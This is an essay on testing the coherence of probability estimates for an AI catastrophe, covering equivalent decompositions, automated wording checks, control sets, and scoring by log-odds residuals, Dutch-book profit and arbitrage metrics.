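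A language model may recognise that a calendar split only requires arithmetic and divide its figure correctly, yet still tend towards equal shares when the cases divide less neatly. The test is therefore worth repeating with a split such as "systems run by companies" and "systems run by anyone else", with labels as short as the original. Those labels add a little content, so the test isolates the effect of the number of cases less well, but the split is closer to the lists that risk modellers use.

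A tester who has identified the bias may still not know which answer to trust. The higher figure is probably better if the examples remind an estimator of a real route to disaster that it had overlooked, and the lower one if they only make a familiar route more vivid. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to unpack broad categories and compare possibilities described in similar detail, instead of weighing one specific diagnosis against an unspecified remainder. A list of causes for an AI disaster could likewise describe "any other cause" in about as much detail as misuse and loss of control.

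## How can equivalent decompositions be generated and verified automatically?

A serious test needs hundreds of decompositions, far more than the handful a person can write by hand, and one missing condition is enough to make a perfect estimator fail the test. A program can handle the logic while a language model writes the sentences.

### The procedure

1. Fix the top event, including its threshold, its end date and the rule for dating the disaster.
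2. List the basic outcomes, which are the finest distinctions that any of the questions will draw. Exactly one of them must happen.
3. Write each question as a set of basic outcomes. A conditional question needs two sets, one for the condition and one for the cases where the condition and the event both hold.
4. Derive new decompositions from these sets by rule.
5. Have a language model put each set into words.
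6. Verify the logic and the wording separately.

With the decade split in two, the running example has six basic outcomes:

| Outcome | Dangerous system in wide use (A) | Serious gap (B) | First disaster | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | 2027–2031 | 0.02 |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | 2032–2036 | 0.04 |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | None | 0.09 |
| 4 | Yes | No | None | 0.35 |
| 5 | No | Yes | None | 0.05 |
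| 6 | No | No | None | 0.45 |

The top event is {1, 2}, A is {1, 2, 3, 4} and B is {1, 2, 3, 5}. The question about B given A pairs the condition {1, 2, 3, 4} with its subset {1, 2, 3}, and the answer is 0.15/0.5 = 0.3. The procedure doesn't use these probabilities, which are included only to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

In this notation, every staged decomposition is a sequence of shrinking sets that starts with all six outcomes and ends with the top event. The original order passes through {1, 2, 3, 4} and then {1, 2, 3}. The answer to each question is the probability of the next set divided by the probability of the current one, so the product is 0.5/1 × 0.15/0.5 × 0.06/0.15, which cancels to 0.06.

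A program can now derive new decompositions. It reorders the stages by taking another route to {1, 2}, for example through {1, 2, 3, 5}. It merges two stages by skipping a set and splits a stage by inserting a set. It changes the partition by dividing {1, 2} differently, here into {1} and {2} for the two periods. It can also divide by cause if the list of outcomes distinguishes causes.

Six outcomes allow 75 sequences, counting the direct question, but most are useless. For example, a sequence that includes {1, 2, 4, 5} would require asking whether "either there is a disaster, or exactly one of the two conditions holds", an unnatural question that few people would read correctly. The program should keep only sets that have a short, plain description.

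### What a program can prove

To check a decomposition, the program replaces each probability with a sum of unknowns, p₁ to p₆, and simplifies. For the order that starts with B, this gives

(p₁+p₂+p₃+p₅) × (p₁+p₂+p₃)/(p₁+p₂+p₃+p₅) × (p₁+p₂)/(p₁+p₂+p₃) = p₁+p₂.

The right-hand side is the probability of the top event. The equation holds whatever the six numbers are, as long as no condition has probability zero, so every coherent estimator must satisfy it.

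A cruder method is to draw six random probabilities and compute both sides. One set of convenient numbers isn't enough, because a wrong formula can give the right result by chance. If the second question is about P(A) instead of P(A given B), the product in the running example is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.04, and the program catches the error. But the same formula gives the correct result when A and B are independent, because P(A) then equals P(A given B).

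The program can't prove that the sentences mean the same thing as the formulas. It can't check whether the sentence written for {1, 2, 3} is true in those three outcomes and false in the rest. It also can't show that the list of outcomes is complete. For example, the table has no row for a disaster without a dangerous system in wide use, which a real estimator may think is possible.

### Ten checks built from a pool of questions

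*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, by Daniel Paleka, Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, describes a system that also automates the writing, using OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o. It starts with base questions from three sources. The team collected over 500 resolved questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, but only 242 passed a filter in which GPT-4o checked, among other things, that the title matched the detailed text and that the criteria for a "yes" were precise. The team drew another 2,621 questions from news articles and used a search tool to find the answers, with an error rate below 5% in the team's testing. GPT-4o also generated 1,000 questions that resolve by 2028.

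The system then combines base questions into sets that must satisfy one of ten rules. Seven are equations, and several match decompositions from earlier sections:

| Check | What coherent answers satisfy | Use for a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(X) + P(not X) = 1 | Disaster or no disaster |
| Paraphrase | P(X) = P(X reworded) | Measuring noise |
| Consequence | P(X) ≤ P(Y) if X implies Y | Earlier and later deadlines |
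| And | P(X and Y) is at most the smaller of P(X) and P(Y), and at least P(X) + P(Y) − 1 | Limits on two stages both holding |
| Or | P(X or Y) is at least the larger of P(X) and P(Y), and at most their sum | Limits on two overlapping causes |
| And-or | P(X) + P(Y) = P(X or Y) + P(X and Y) | Overlapping causes |
| But | P(X or Y) = P(X) + P(Y but not X) | Causes with a priority rule |
| Conditional | P(X) × P(Y given X) = P(X and Y) | Two stages |
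| Double conditional | P(X) × P(Y given X) × P(Z given X and Y) = P(X and Y and Z) | Three stages |
| Expected evidence | P(X) = P(X given Y) × P(Y) + P(X given not Y) × (1 − P(Y)) | Splitting on whether a condition holds |

Combining questions at random produces nonsense, such as asking for SpaceX's value in 2030 given Sri Lanka's rice harvest in 2040. A model therefore scores 2,000 candidate combinations for relevance, and the system keeps the best 200 for each check that needs more than one base question. GPT-4o writes the combined questions, and ordinary code calculates their dates. A final GPT-4o call rejects sets that lack the intended structure.

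The prompt recommends "Will either of the following occur?" followed by a lettered list, because "Will P happen or will Q happen?" sounds like a request to choose between them. The combined question also has to include every detail of both originals, because the forecaster never sees them. Paleka and colleagues thought that only the newest models of the time could manage this. They considered listing the two original questions and stating how to combine them, but rejected this partly because the unnatural format might change how models forecast. For a catastrophe test, listing the originals looks like the better choice because it removes a step at which the meaning can change.

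The prompt that checks implications includes an example of a hidden assumption. If at least half of the world's population lives in Asia in 2050, then Asia probably has at least three billion people, but this follows only if the world's population is large enough, so the judge must reject the pair. A catastrophe test could easily contain the same mistake. "Kills at least ten million people" implies "kills at least 0.1% of humanity" only while there are no more than ten billion people.

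An obvious weakness of the system is that GPT-4o both writes and checks the sets. If it misreads a condition when writing, it may well misread it again when checking. The system also combines whatever events are in the pool, whereas a risk test starts with the top event and breaks it down. All the questions in a risk test therefore concern the same catastrophe, so relevance scoring matters much less.

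### Clusters around a single question

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, by Kate Yuan, Rohan Alur and colleagues, is closer to what a risk test needs because it starts from one question and builds outward. Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model from April 2026, writes three kinds of set around each question: its complement, a partition of all the possible outcomes with the original question as one case, and a nested chain in which each event implies the next. The team uses these clusters in a system that reconciles conflicting forecasts. Its test set contains 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark, and a model acting as judge discarded the sets that it considered invalid:

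| Kind of set | Candidates | Approved | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complement | 1,581 | 1,580 | 0.1% |
| Nested chain | 1,587 | 1,562 | 1.6% |
| Partition | 404 | 369 | 8.7% |

Partitions fail most often, probably because they must have no gaps or overlaps, while a complement only needs a correctly placed "not". Dividing a catastrophe by cause presents the same difficulty.

The team then read 50 approved sets of each kind and found no errors. This is encouraging, but the samples are so small that if 5.8% of the approved sets of one kind were faulty, there would still be a 5% chance of finding none, because 0.942⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05. Yuan and colleagues get a lower upper limit of 2.0% on the error rate by pooling all 150 sets, which assumes that the three kinds are equally common. For partitions alone, where errors seem most likely, the limit is still 5.8%. The audit covered only approved sets, so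 it doesn't measure how many good sets the judge rejected.

These sets cover deadlines and causes, but none contains a conditional question, so they can't provide the stages of a chain or the hazards of successive periods. Conditional questions may well have a higher error rate, since the writer has to keep the condition separate from the event.

Even if only 2% of question sets are faulty, they can account for most of the inconsistencies a test finds. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 sets are faulty and all 20 produce a visible gap, while the estimator is truly inconsistent on 1% of the rest. The test then flags about 30 sets, and two thirds of those are faulty. This share grows as the estimator becomes more consistent. Longer decompositions are also more likely to contain an error. If each question has a 2% chance of being misworded, 11% of six-question sets contain at least one misworded question.

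### What software testers have learned

Software engineers have worked on this problem for longer, using metamorphic testing, which checks several runs of a program against one another. The method goes back to *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998), which includes an example that is almost a decomposition test. It is hard to verify that a program has found the shortest route across a large network. But if the route from x to y passes through v, the shortest distances from x to v and from v to y must add up to the total. A planted bug makes the program return the wrong total, and asking for the two legs separately exposes the error.

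*From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) explains that a tester can define a relation once and then apply it to any number of generated inputs without labelling any correct answers. The tester can rerun the same tests whenever the model or the prompt changes, and a shift in the failure rate signals a change in behaviour.

The method is less exact when applied to language. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 relations from earlier work and used 36 of them to run about 561,000 tests on GPT-4 and two open models. A typical relation is that paraphrasing a text should leave the answer unchanged. On average, 18% of the tests failed, but when the researchers inspected more than 900 of the failures by hand, only 62% were real faults in the model. The most common cause of false alarms was that the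 automatic rewriting had changed the input too much or too little. For example, one rewrite changed "capital" to "apitpul" in the question "What is the capital of Chile?"

They contrast this with testing a program that squares numbers, where the tester can change x to −x exactly, so any difference in the output is a bug. Their other main source of false alarms was deciding whether two free-text answers meant the same thing. A test of a risk estimator avoids nearly all of that problem because the estimator's answers are numbers. Its false alarms would come mainly from questions that aren't equivalent.

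Averaging over repeated runs removes random variation in the estimator's answers but not the tester's mistakes, because a question about the wrong event is still about the wrong event however often the tester repeats it. Cho and colleagues ran every failed test nine more times. Among the failures they had inspected, 21% of the real faults failed all ten runs, compared with 46% of the false alarms that came from bad rewriting.

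### Can a model build the tree as well?

In the procedure above, a person chooses the basic outcomes. Engineers have tried using language models for this too, mostly for fault trees, and the results depend heavily on the information the model is given.

A fault tree generated by a language model can look plausible but be wrong. In an early attempt, *Impact of Generative AI (Large Language Models) on the PRA model construction*, Rychkov, Picoco and Caleca (2024) asked Microsoft's Copilot for the fault tree of a system that needs at least two of its three components to work. The system fails if any two components fail, so the tree should include three pairs. Copilot's tree included A with B and A with C but omitted B with C. If each component fails independently with probability 0.1, the correct probability of system failure is 0.028, but Copilot's tree gives 0.019, about a third too low. A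 program that lists all eight combinations of working and failed components would find the missing pair.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Automated Fault Tree Generation with a Constraint Driven Large Language Model*, got much better results on a real system, the backup water supply for the steam generators in a Korean reactor design. They gave a customised GPT model the piping diagram, a written description, a list of failure modes, the failure probabilities, and rules such as using an OR gate for components in series. In all 20 runs, the tree matched the experts' tree on the probability of the top event (1.45 in 100,000) and the number of minimal cut sets (6,184), which are combinations of failures just sufficient to cause that event.

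Matching both figures is strong evidence that the logic is the same, though two trees could have the same number of cut sets without having the same cut sets. In *Structured Reasoning for Fault Tree Generation through Schema-Guided Decomposition*, Kim, Souza and colleagues (2026) propose comparing the cut sets themselves, because trees that look different can have the same logic, but they leave the application to future work. Like comparing sets of basic outcomes, this method considers only which combinations lead to the top event, not how someone drew the decomposition. It requires trees that a program can read. *JFTA-Bench* (2026) provides 126 of them as structured text, most of them written by models and reviewed by experts.

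Models do worse with unorganised material. Venkatesh, Oudmans and Zurfluh (2026), in *ACE*, had three small open models draw bow-tie diagrams, which show the causes of an accident on one side and its consequences on the other. The models often scored above 0.8 out of 1 for agreement with an expert's diagram when they were given tables of failure modes and strict instructions. When they were given ordinary prose, they invented causes and misplaced real ones. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) tested models on a standard method for finding hazards in industrial plants, and only 19% to 37% of the scenarios they wrote made sense. Current models are stronger than those in these studies and would probably do better.

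An AI catastrophe has no piping diagram, so the prose results are more relevant. Shentu and Trapp (2025) argue that a human analyst should drive the analysis while the model only suggests further causes, and that division of work also suits a consistency test. A list that omits less obvious causes does less harm in a consistency test than in a risk assessment, as long as it includes a case for any other cause.

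### Checking the wording

Once the program has verified the formulas, the tester has to check whether each sentence expresses the right set of outcomes. One way is to translate the sentence back, and the version described here is a design proposal. A model that hasn't seen the formulas gets one sentence and the table of six outcomes, without the probabilities. It labels each outcome "yes" or "no" according to the answer to the question, or "not applicable" if the question's condition fails. For "Given that a dangerous system is in wide use, will the safeguards have a serious gap?", the correct labels are yes for outcomes 1 to 3, no for 4, and not applicable for 5 and 6. If the writer has turned the condition into an "and", the labels for 5 and 6 become no, and the program detects the mismatch.

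The six outcomes are clear-cut, but ambiguous cases tend to fall near the boundaries. The tester can add short invented histories close to each boundary, such as a disaster that begins just before 2032 and continues into that year, or one that reaches ten million deaths only in 2038. If two models differ on whether a history counts as a disaster, the definition needs revision.

The models that check the wording should come from a different developer than the model that wrote it, to make shared misreadings less likely. If possible, they should also come from a different developer than the estimator. If a checker and the estimator misread a sentence in the same way, the checker will approve it and the resulting gap between estimates will look like incoherence.

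Human readers remain the final check. By the arithmetic of the audit by Yuan and colleagues, they must read about 300 approved sets and find no errors to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all approved sets are faulty. They should judge the wording before they see any answers, and should not read only the sets where the estimator's answers disagreed. Mistakes do the most harm in those sets, but a reader who knows that there is a gap to explain will look harder for a flaw in the question, and may find one that isn't there.

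A tester can check a template by applying it to past events, because the answers can be looked up and don't depend on anyone's reading of an imaginary case. For example, the answer to "Did an earthquake kill at least 50,000 people between the start of 2005 and the end of 2008?" is yes. If the template splits this question into whether such an earthquake happened in 2005–2006 and whether one happened in 2007–2008, both answers are also yes, because of the Kashmir earthquake in 2005 and the Sichuan earthquake in 2008. Counting each yes as 1, the parts add up to 2 but the whole is 1, so the template is wrong. Asking whether the first such earthquake happened in each period fixes the template, because the second answer becomes no.

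For a chain of stages, the top event happened if and only if every stage resolved yes. After the first no, the later questions are void because their conditions failed. A single past case tests only the outcome that occurred, so the tester needs cases that ended in different ways, and checking a template for rare disasters only against decades without one tests very little of it.

### Controls

Once the wording passes every check, the estimator's answers may still disagree, or they may agree perfectly. To interpret either result, the tester needs to know how the test behaves when the right result is known in advance. The controls proposed here provide that information.

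The first kind is a set that is deliberately not equivalent to the direct question. The most useful faults are those for which logic fixes the direction of the gap:

| Deliberate fault | Recombined answer of a coherent estimator | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out "any other cause" | No higher than the direct answer | 5% instead of 6% |
| Count disasters with two causes twice | No lower than the direct answer | 7.5% instead of 6% |
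| Ask the parts about one million deaths and the whole about ten million | No lower than the direct answer | Depends on the risk of smaller disasters |
| Drop a condition from one stage | Could move either way | 4% instead of 6% |

A test that can't distinguish 5% from 6% will also miss a real inconsistency of that size, so these sets show how small a gap the test can detect. The tester can predict the gap from the estimator's answers. If the estimator gives disasters from other causes a 1% probability, leaving that case out should lower its total by one percentage point.

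Broken sets can also reveal an estimator that adjusts its answers so that they add up, which matters most when it sees all the questions in one conversation. Suppose it gives 6% for the whole and then gives estimates for misuse and loss of control that add up to 6%, although the list omits the other causes, to which it gives 1% when asked separately. Its agreement on the proper sets is then very weak evidence of consistency, because it would have made any list add up. The altered death threshold tests whether the estimator reads the details. An estimator that gives the same answers for one million deaths as for ten million may be responding to the general topic.

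Pure rewordings, the opposite control, leave the logic unchanged, so any difference in the answers comes from the phrasing or from chance. The tester should reword the whole decomposition and recombine its answers, because a product is noisier than a single answer. If each of three answers varies by about 10% from one run to the next, independently of the others, their product varies by about 17%. A 15% gap between the direct and recombined answers would then be unremarkable, even if rewording the direct question alone hardly changed its answer.

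Repeating a set word for word lets the tester separate chance variation from the effects of phrasing. The tester can mix all these controls among the real sets, in the same format, so that neither the estimator nor the human readers can tell them apart.

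## How should disagreement be scored?

Suppose an estimator has answered every question about the running example, and its answers disagree:

| Decomposition | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 6% | 6% |
| Stages, A first | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 | 10% |
| Stages, B first | 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 7.2% |
| Ten yearly hazards | 1% each | 9.6% |
| Main cause: misuse, loss of control, other | 4% + 5% + 3% | 12% |

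A coherent estimator would give the same result in every row. The direct answer is correct here because the example stipulates 6%, but someone testing estimates for a real catastrophe wouldn't know that. How bad the disagreement looks depends a good deal on how we measure it.

### Points, ratios and log-odds

There are three simple ways to compare each recombined answer with the direct answer:

| Decomposition | Difference in points | Ratio to direct answer | Residual in log-odds |
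|---|---|---|---|
| Stages, A first | 4.0 | 1.67 | −0.55 |
| Stages, B first | 1.2 | 1.20 | −0.20 |
| Yearly hazards | 3.6 | 1.59 | −0.50 |
| Main causes | 6.0 | 2.00 | −0.76 |

The difference in percentage points matters most to someone weighing expected harm. If a disaster would kill at least ten million people, six extra points of risk add at least 600,000 expected deaths. But a difference in points doesn't show the level of the risk. Answers of 50% and 56% are also six points apart, and most people would call that rough agreement. Answers of 0.1% and 1% are less than one point apart, although the second is ten times the first.

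The ratio corrects this for small risks, but it depends on whether we compare the chances of disaster or of no disaster. The estimator's two answers for the risk of disaster, 6% and 12%, have a ratio of 2, but the same answers imply a 94% and 88% chance of no disaster, a ratio of only 1.07.

Log-odds avoid that problem. The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The direct answer, 0.06, has log-odds of −2.75, and the answer recombined from the causes, 0.12, has log-odds of −1.99. The residual is the direct log-odds minus the recombined log-odds, here −0.76. A negative residual means that the recombined answer is higher than the direct one. If the tester asks about "no disaster" instead, the residual changes sign but keeps its size.

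*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) uses this residual to compare language models' direct answers with their recombined ones. The residual does not show how much is at stake. Moving from one in a million to two in a million gives a residual of 0.69, nearly as large as moving from 6% to 12%. It is also hard to interpret without knowing the level of risk, since a residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50% but about 0.6 near 6%.

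Answers of exactly 0 or 1 have no finite log-odds, so Potash clips answers, raising those below 1% to 1% and lowering those above 99% to 99%. This is reasonable for Potash's questions, whose correct answers mostly lie well inside those limits. It would be a serious mistake in a test of rare catastrophes, because answers of 0.01% and 0.9% would both become 1% and the residual would be zero. Even in Potash's data, widening the limits to 0.1% and 99.9% raised one model's average residual from 0.26 to 0.37.

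A tester can set the limit far below the smallest risk of interest, but should still count the zeros separately, because the residual for a zero depends mostly on the limit chosen. For example, if an estimator answers 0 directly and its estimates for the parts combine to 6%, the residual is −6.5 with a limit of one in ten thousand and −11.1 with a limit of one in a million.

### Betting against the estimator

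All three comparisons take one pair of answers at a time, but a Dutch book can score a whole set of answers at once. A Dutch book is a set of bets, at a forecaster's stated probabilities, that makes the forecaster lose whatever happens. Bruno de Finetti proved that such bets exist exactly when the probabilities are incoherent.

A bet with a stake of 1 on an event costs the stated probability and pays 1 if the event happens. If the stated probability is 6%, the bet costs 0.06. A trader may also sell this bet, collecting 0.06 and paying 1 if the event happens.

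Doubling every stake doubles the guaranteed profit, so the profit can't be used to score disagreement unless we fix the size of the bets. For this reason, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses Dutch books only as a yes-or-no test. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, instead limit the total stake to 1 and find the largest profit that the trader can guarantee.

They begin with the finest outcomes that the questions distinguish, just like the basic outcomes used to generate decompositions. For the direct question and the three causes, there are four. An incidence matrix records which events happen in which outcomes:

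| Event | Misuse disaster | Loss-of-control disaster | Other disaster | No disaster | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any disaster | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6% |
| Mainly misuse | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4% |
| Mainly loss of control | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5% |
| Mainly other | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3% |

Write Mᵢⱼ for the entry in row i and column j, pᵢ for the stated probability of event i, and bᵢ for the trader's stake on it, which is negative for a sale. If outcome j happens, the trader's total profit is the sum of bᵢ × (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) over all the events. The score is

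largest guaranteed profit = max over b of [min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ)], with Σᵢ|bᵢ| ≤ 1.

The inner minimum gives the trader's worst outcome, and the outer maximum gives the stakes that make it as good as possible. This optimisation problem is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly even with many events.

In the example, the trader buys a quarter of a unit on "any disaster" for 0.25 × 0.06 = 0.015. The trader also sells a quarter of a unit on each cause, for 0.25 × 0.12 = 0.03 in total. If there is no disaster, nobody pays out. If there is one, the trader receives 0.25 from the first bet and pays 0.25 on whichever cause it was. The trader therefore keeps 0.015 in every case. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the same recipe for a whole and two exclusive parts.)

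Andrews and Sarkar show that this profit equals the distance from the stated answers to the nearest coherent ones, measured as the largest change to any single answer. Here the nearest coherent set raises the whole from 6% to 7.5% and lowers the causes to 2.5%, 3.5% and 1.5%, which add up to 7.5%. No answer moves by more than 1.5 percentage points, so the distance is 0.015.

The profit can't be larger than that distance. If the coherent answers were the true probabilities, a bet priced at those answers would make nothing on average. The stated prices differ from them by at most 0.015, so the trader would gain at most 0.015 on average per unit staked, and a guaranteed profit can't exceed the average profit. The harder half of the proof, that some set of bets always reaches this limit, uses the minimax theorem from game theory.

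The equality also limits how much profit rounding alone can produce. If a coherent estimator rounds its answers to four decimal places, each moves by at most 0.00005, so the profit can't exceed 0.00005. With answers in whole percentages, the limit is 0.005. The example's 0.015 is three times that, so rounding to whole percentages can't account for it.

The score depends on how the stakes are limited. *Measures of incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2002) gives the example of a bookmaker who offers 0.6 on an event and 0.6 on its complement. The guaranteed loss is 0.1 per unit of total stake, but 0.2 per unit of the largest single stake. For the whole and its causes, the same change raises the score from 0.015 to 0.06. Neither figure is more correct, so anyone who quotes such a score has to state the limit too.

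### Why small risks score low

A guaranteed profit of 0.015 sounds small for an estimator whose probabilities for the separate causes add up to twice its probability for the catastrophe as a whole. The profit would also be 0.015 if the whole were 50% and the causes added up to 56%. If the whole were 0.1% and the causes added up to 1%, the profit would be only 0.00225, even though the two figures differ by a factor of ten.

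A distance measured in percentage points is always small when the answers are small. Giving zero probability to a disaster and to each of its causes is coherent, so the distance from a set of answers about them to the nearest coherent set can never exceed the largest answer. An estimator that gives only answers below 0.1% will therefore score below 0.001, however inconsistent its answers are.

Dividing the causes more finely can lower the score further. With ten causes instead of three and the same six-point gap, the trader has to spread the stake over eleven bets and makes 0.06/11, or about 0.0055. But adding questions to an existing set never lowers the score, since the trader can ignore them. Scores are therefore comparable only between estimators that answered the same questions.

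For catastrophes, I would use the Dutch-book profit to check that no contradiction in the set of estimates has gone unnoticed, and the residual to judge the contradiction's size. The profit doesn't forecast real losses, because an incoherent forecaster can refuse to bet and nobody is trading against a risk estimate. *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value* (2022) also argues that the degree to which someone is open to a Dutch book is a poor measure of how well their probabilities guide action.

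### Bets that can be cancelled

Estimating stages and hazards requires conditional questions, each of which corresponds to a bet that can be called off. *Handout for Phil 4300*, from a philosophy course, defines a bet on A given B as one that wins if both are true, loses if B is true and A is false, and pays nothing either way if B is false.

With such bets, a trader can exploit the gap between the direct answer of 6% and the 10% from the stages with A first:

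| Bet | No A | A, no serious gap | A and B, no disaster | Disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell A, stake 0.2 at 50% | +0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Sell B given A, stake 0.4 at 50% | cancelled | +0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Sell C given A and B, stake 1 at 40% | cancelled | cancelled | +0.40 | −0.60 |
| Buy C, stake 1 at 6% | −0.06 | −0.06 | −0.06 | +0.94 |
| Total | +0.04 | +0.04 | +0.04 | +0.04 |

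If A happens, the trader owes 0.2 on the first bet and collects 0.2 by selling the second. If B happens too, the trader owes 0.4 on the second bet and collects 0.4 by selling the third. The three sales therefore amount to selling a bet on the disaster for 0.10, and the trader buys the same bet back for 0.06.

The linear program stays the same, except that a cancelled bet contributes zero to the profit. The stakes above add up to 2.6, so the profit per unit staked is 0.04/2.6, or 0.0154, and no other bets on these four questions do better. The profit for the causes is lower, at 0.0150, even though their gap is six points instead of four. For the yearly hazards, the gap is 3.6 points but the profit is only 0.0034, because the trader needs eleven bets. So ranking decompositions by profit can give a different order from ranking them by gap.

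### Two scores with a tolerance

The arbitrage metric in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* instead keeps the profit finite by using a hypothetical market maker, who starts from the forecaster's probabilities and changes the price as the trader buys or sells. Moving the price of an event from p to r earns the trader ln r − ln p if the event happens, and ln(1 − r) − ln(1 − p) if it doesn't.

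The simplest check has two prices, p and q, for the same event. The trader moves both to a common price, chosen so that the profit is the same whether or not the event happens. That price is the average of p and q in log-odds, and the profit is

V = −2 ln(√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q))).

For 6% and 10%, the common price is 7.8% and V is 0.0055. A two-stage check uses the same formula, with the product of the two stage estimates in place of q. A cancelled question earns nothing, like the cancelled bets above. The same reasoning extends the formula to longer chains of stages and to hazards.

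Paleka and colleagues count a set as inconsistent if V is at least 0.01. They chose this tolerance to match the inconsistency of giving one party a 50% chance of winning an election and the other 60%, when exactly one must win.

Their frequentist metric asks whether chance could explain the gap. Imagine a forecaster that runs a perfect simulation of the world 400 times for each question and reports how often the event happens. Its answers would vary with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/400). For two answers to the same question, the score is

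v = |p − q| / √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) + 0.001),

where the 0.001 prevents division by zero. The tolerance is 0.129, which corresponds to 2.58 standard deviations, so the imagined forecaster would exceed it about 1% of the time.

With three stages a, b and c and a direct answer d, an error in one stage reaches the product multiplied by the other two stages. The score becomes

v = |abc − d| / √((bc)²a(1 − a) + (ac)²b(1 − b) + (ab)²c(1 − c) + d(1 − d) + 0.001).

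The paper has no ready-made checks for ten hazards or three causes, but its method extends to both:

| Decomposition | Profit per unit staked | Arbitrage metric (tolerance 0.01) | Frequentist metric (tolerance 0.129) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stages, A first | 0.0154 | 0.0055 | 0.132 |
| Stages, B first | 0.0045 | 0.0006 | 0.042 |
| Yearly hazards | 0.0034 | 0.0045 | 0.095 |
| Main causes | 0.0150 | 0.0108 | 0.145 |

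The decomposition by causes fails both tests. The decomposition by stages with A first fails one and passes the other, so a tester who reported only a pass or a fail could get either result for it by choosing the metric.

Both tolerances suit election questions much better than rare disasters. The arbitrage metric is more sensitive to a given difference in percentage points near 0% or 100% than near 50%, as Paleka and colleagues intended. But for small risks V is roughly (√p − √q)², which stays below 0.01 whenever both answers are below 1%. If an estimator gives one in a million for one wording of a question and 0.9% for another, its answers differ by a factor of 9,000 and still pass both tests. A tester of catastrophic risks therefore needs a tolerance in log-odds, or a much stricter one on these scales.

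### Noise and lasting inconsistency

A single residual doesn't show whether the estimator is lastingly inconsistent or its answers merely vary from one attempt to the next. Asking again would help only with the variation. In Potash's tests, two models had the same average residual and varied about equally with the wording, but only one showed clear signs of lasting inconsistency.

To separate the two, Potash puts the same questions in three wordings, beginning "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". Each residual is then the sum of a lasting part, which is the same in all three wordings, and noise, which varies. Here are invented residuals for two of the decompositions:

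| Decomposition | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stages, B first | −0.20 | +0.10 | −0.50 | −0.20 | 0.09 |
| Main causes | −0.76 | −1.06 | −0.46 | −0.76 | 0.09 |

The calculation has three steps:

1. Average the variances to estimate the noise. Here the noise variance is 0.09, so the typical noise in one residual is √0.09 = 0.3.
2. Square each decomposition's average residual and take the mean of the squares, which is (0.04 + 0.578)/2 = 0.309.
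3. Subtract a third of the noise variance, 0.03, and take the square root. The result, √0.279 = 0.53, is the persistent residual.

The subtraction is necessary because an average of three noisy numbers is still noisy. Even if the lasting part were zero, the averages would differ slightly from zero, and squaring would make every difference positive. If the subtraction gives a negative result, Potash sets the persistent residual to zero.

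The persistent residual combines a lean shared by all the decompositions with the spread around that lean. Here the shared lean is −0.48, the mean of −0.20 and −0.76, and the spread is 0.22 after the same correction for noise. The squares of the two add up to the square of the persistent residual. A fixed adjustment could remove the shared lean but not the spread.

For a single decomposition, the noise in the average is 0.3/√3, or about 0.17. The −0.20 for the stages with B first could easily be chance, but the −0.76 for the causes is more than four times the noise. A real test needs many more than two sets, and an interval around the persistent residual. Potash computes this interval by repeatedly resampling the sets. It counts inconsistency as detected only if the interval excludes zero, because the square root tends to be too high when the true value is near zero.

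The correction cannot distinguish lasting inconsistency in the estimator from question flaws that survive rewording. The three openings are also very similar, so with more varied wordings, some of the inconsistency that appears lasting might turn out to be noise.

In *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026) make a similar separation for models that update on new data. They divide the squared systematic shift in a model's predictions by the variation in its updates, so that they can compare models whose predictions change by different amounts.

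### Longer chains drift further

Small errors in separate stages multiply, so longer chains drift further from the correct value. Independent errors partly cancel, and the typical error then grows only with the square root of the number of stages, but errors in the same direction build up much faster:

| Stages | Typical error of the product, independent 10% errors | Error of the product, every stage 10% too high |
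|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17% | 33% |
| 6 | 24% | 77% |
| 10 | 32% | 159% |

A single tolerance therefore unfairly penalizes long decompositions. Suppose the tester flags any gap above 25%, the direct answer has no noise, and the stage estimates have independent errors of 10% each. An estimator whose underlying views are perfectly coherent would then fail about 15% of the time with three stages and about 43% with ten.

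How the error changes with the number of stages depends on the kind of noise, though. The imagined forecaster with 400 simulations has a typical error of about 20% on a direct answer of 6%, because the disaster occurs in only about 24 runs. If it splits the same risk into three equal stages of 39% each, with 400 runs for every question, the typical error of the product falls to about 11%, because three middling probabilities are easier for it to estimate than one small one. Nobody knows in advance which pattern a language model will follow, so the tester should repeat whole decompositions of each length and measure how much the recombined answers vary.

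Repetition won't reveal a shared error, such as rounding every yearly hazard up to 1%, because it is the same in every run.

### Finding where the answers part

In the example, both orders of the stages end with the same question, the probability of disaster given A and B, and the estimator answers 0.4 both times. The earlier answers imply that the probability of A and B together is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% with A first and 0.3 × 0.6 = 18% with B first. Multiplying each by 0.4 gives the final estimates of 10% and 7.2%, so the whole difference between the two orders comes from the earlier answers. The direct answer of 6% implies a third figure for A and B together, 0.06/0.4 = 15%.

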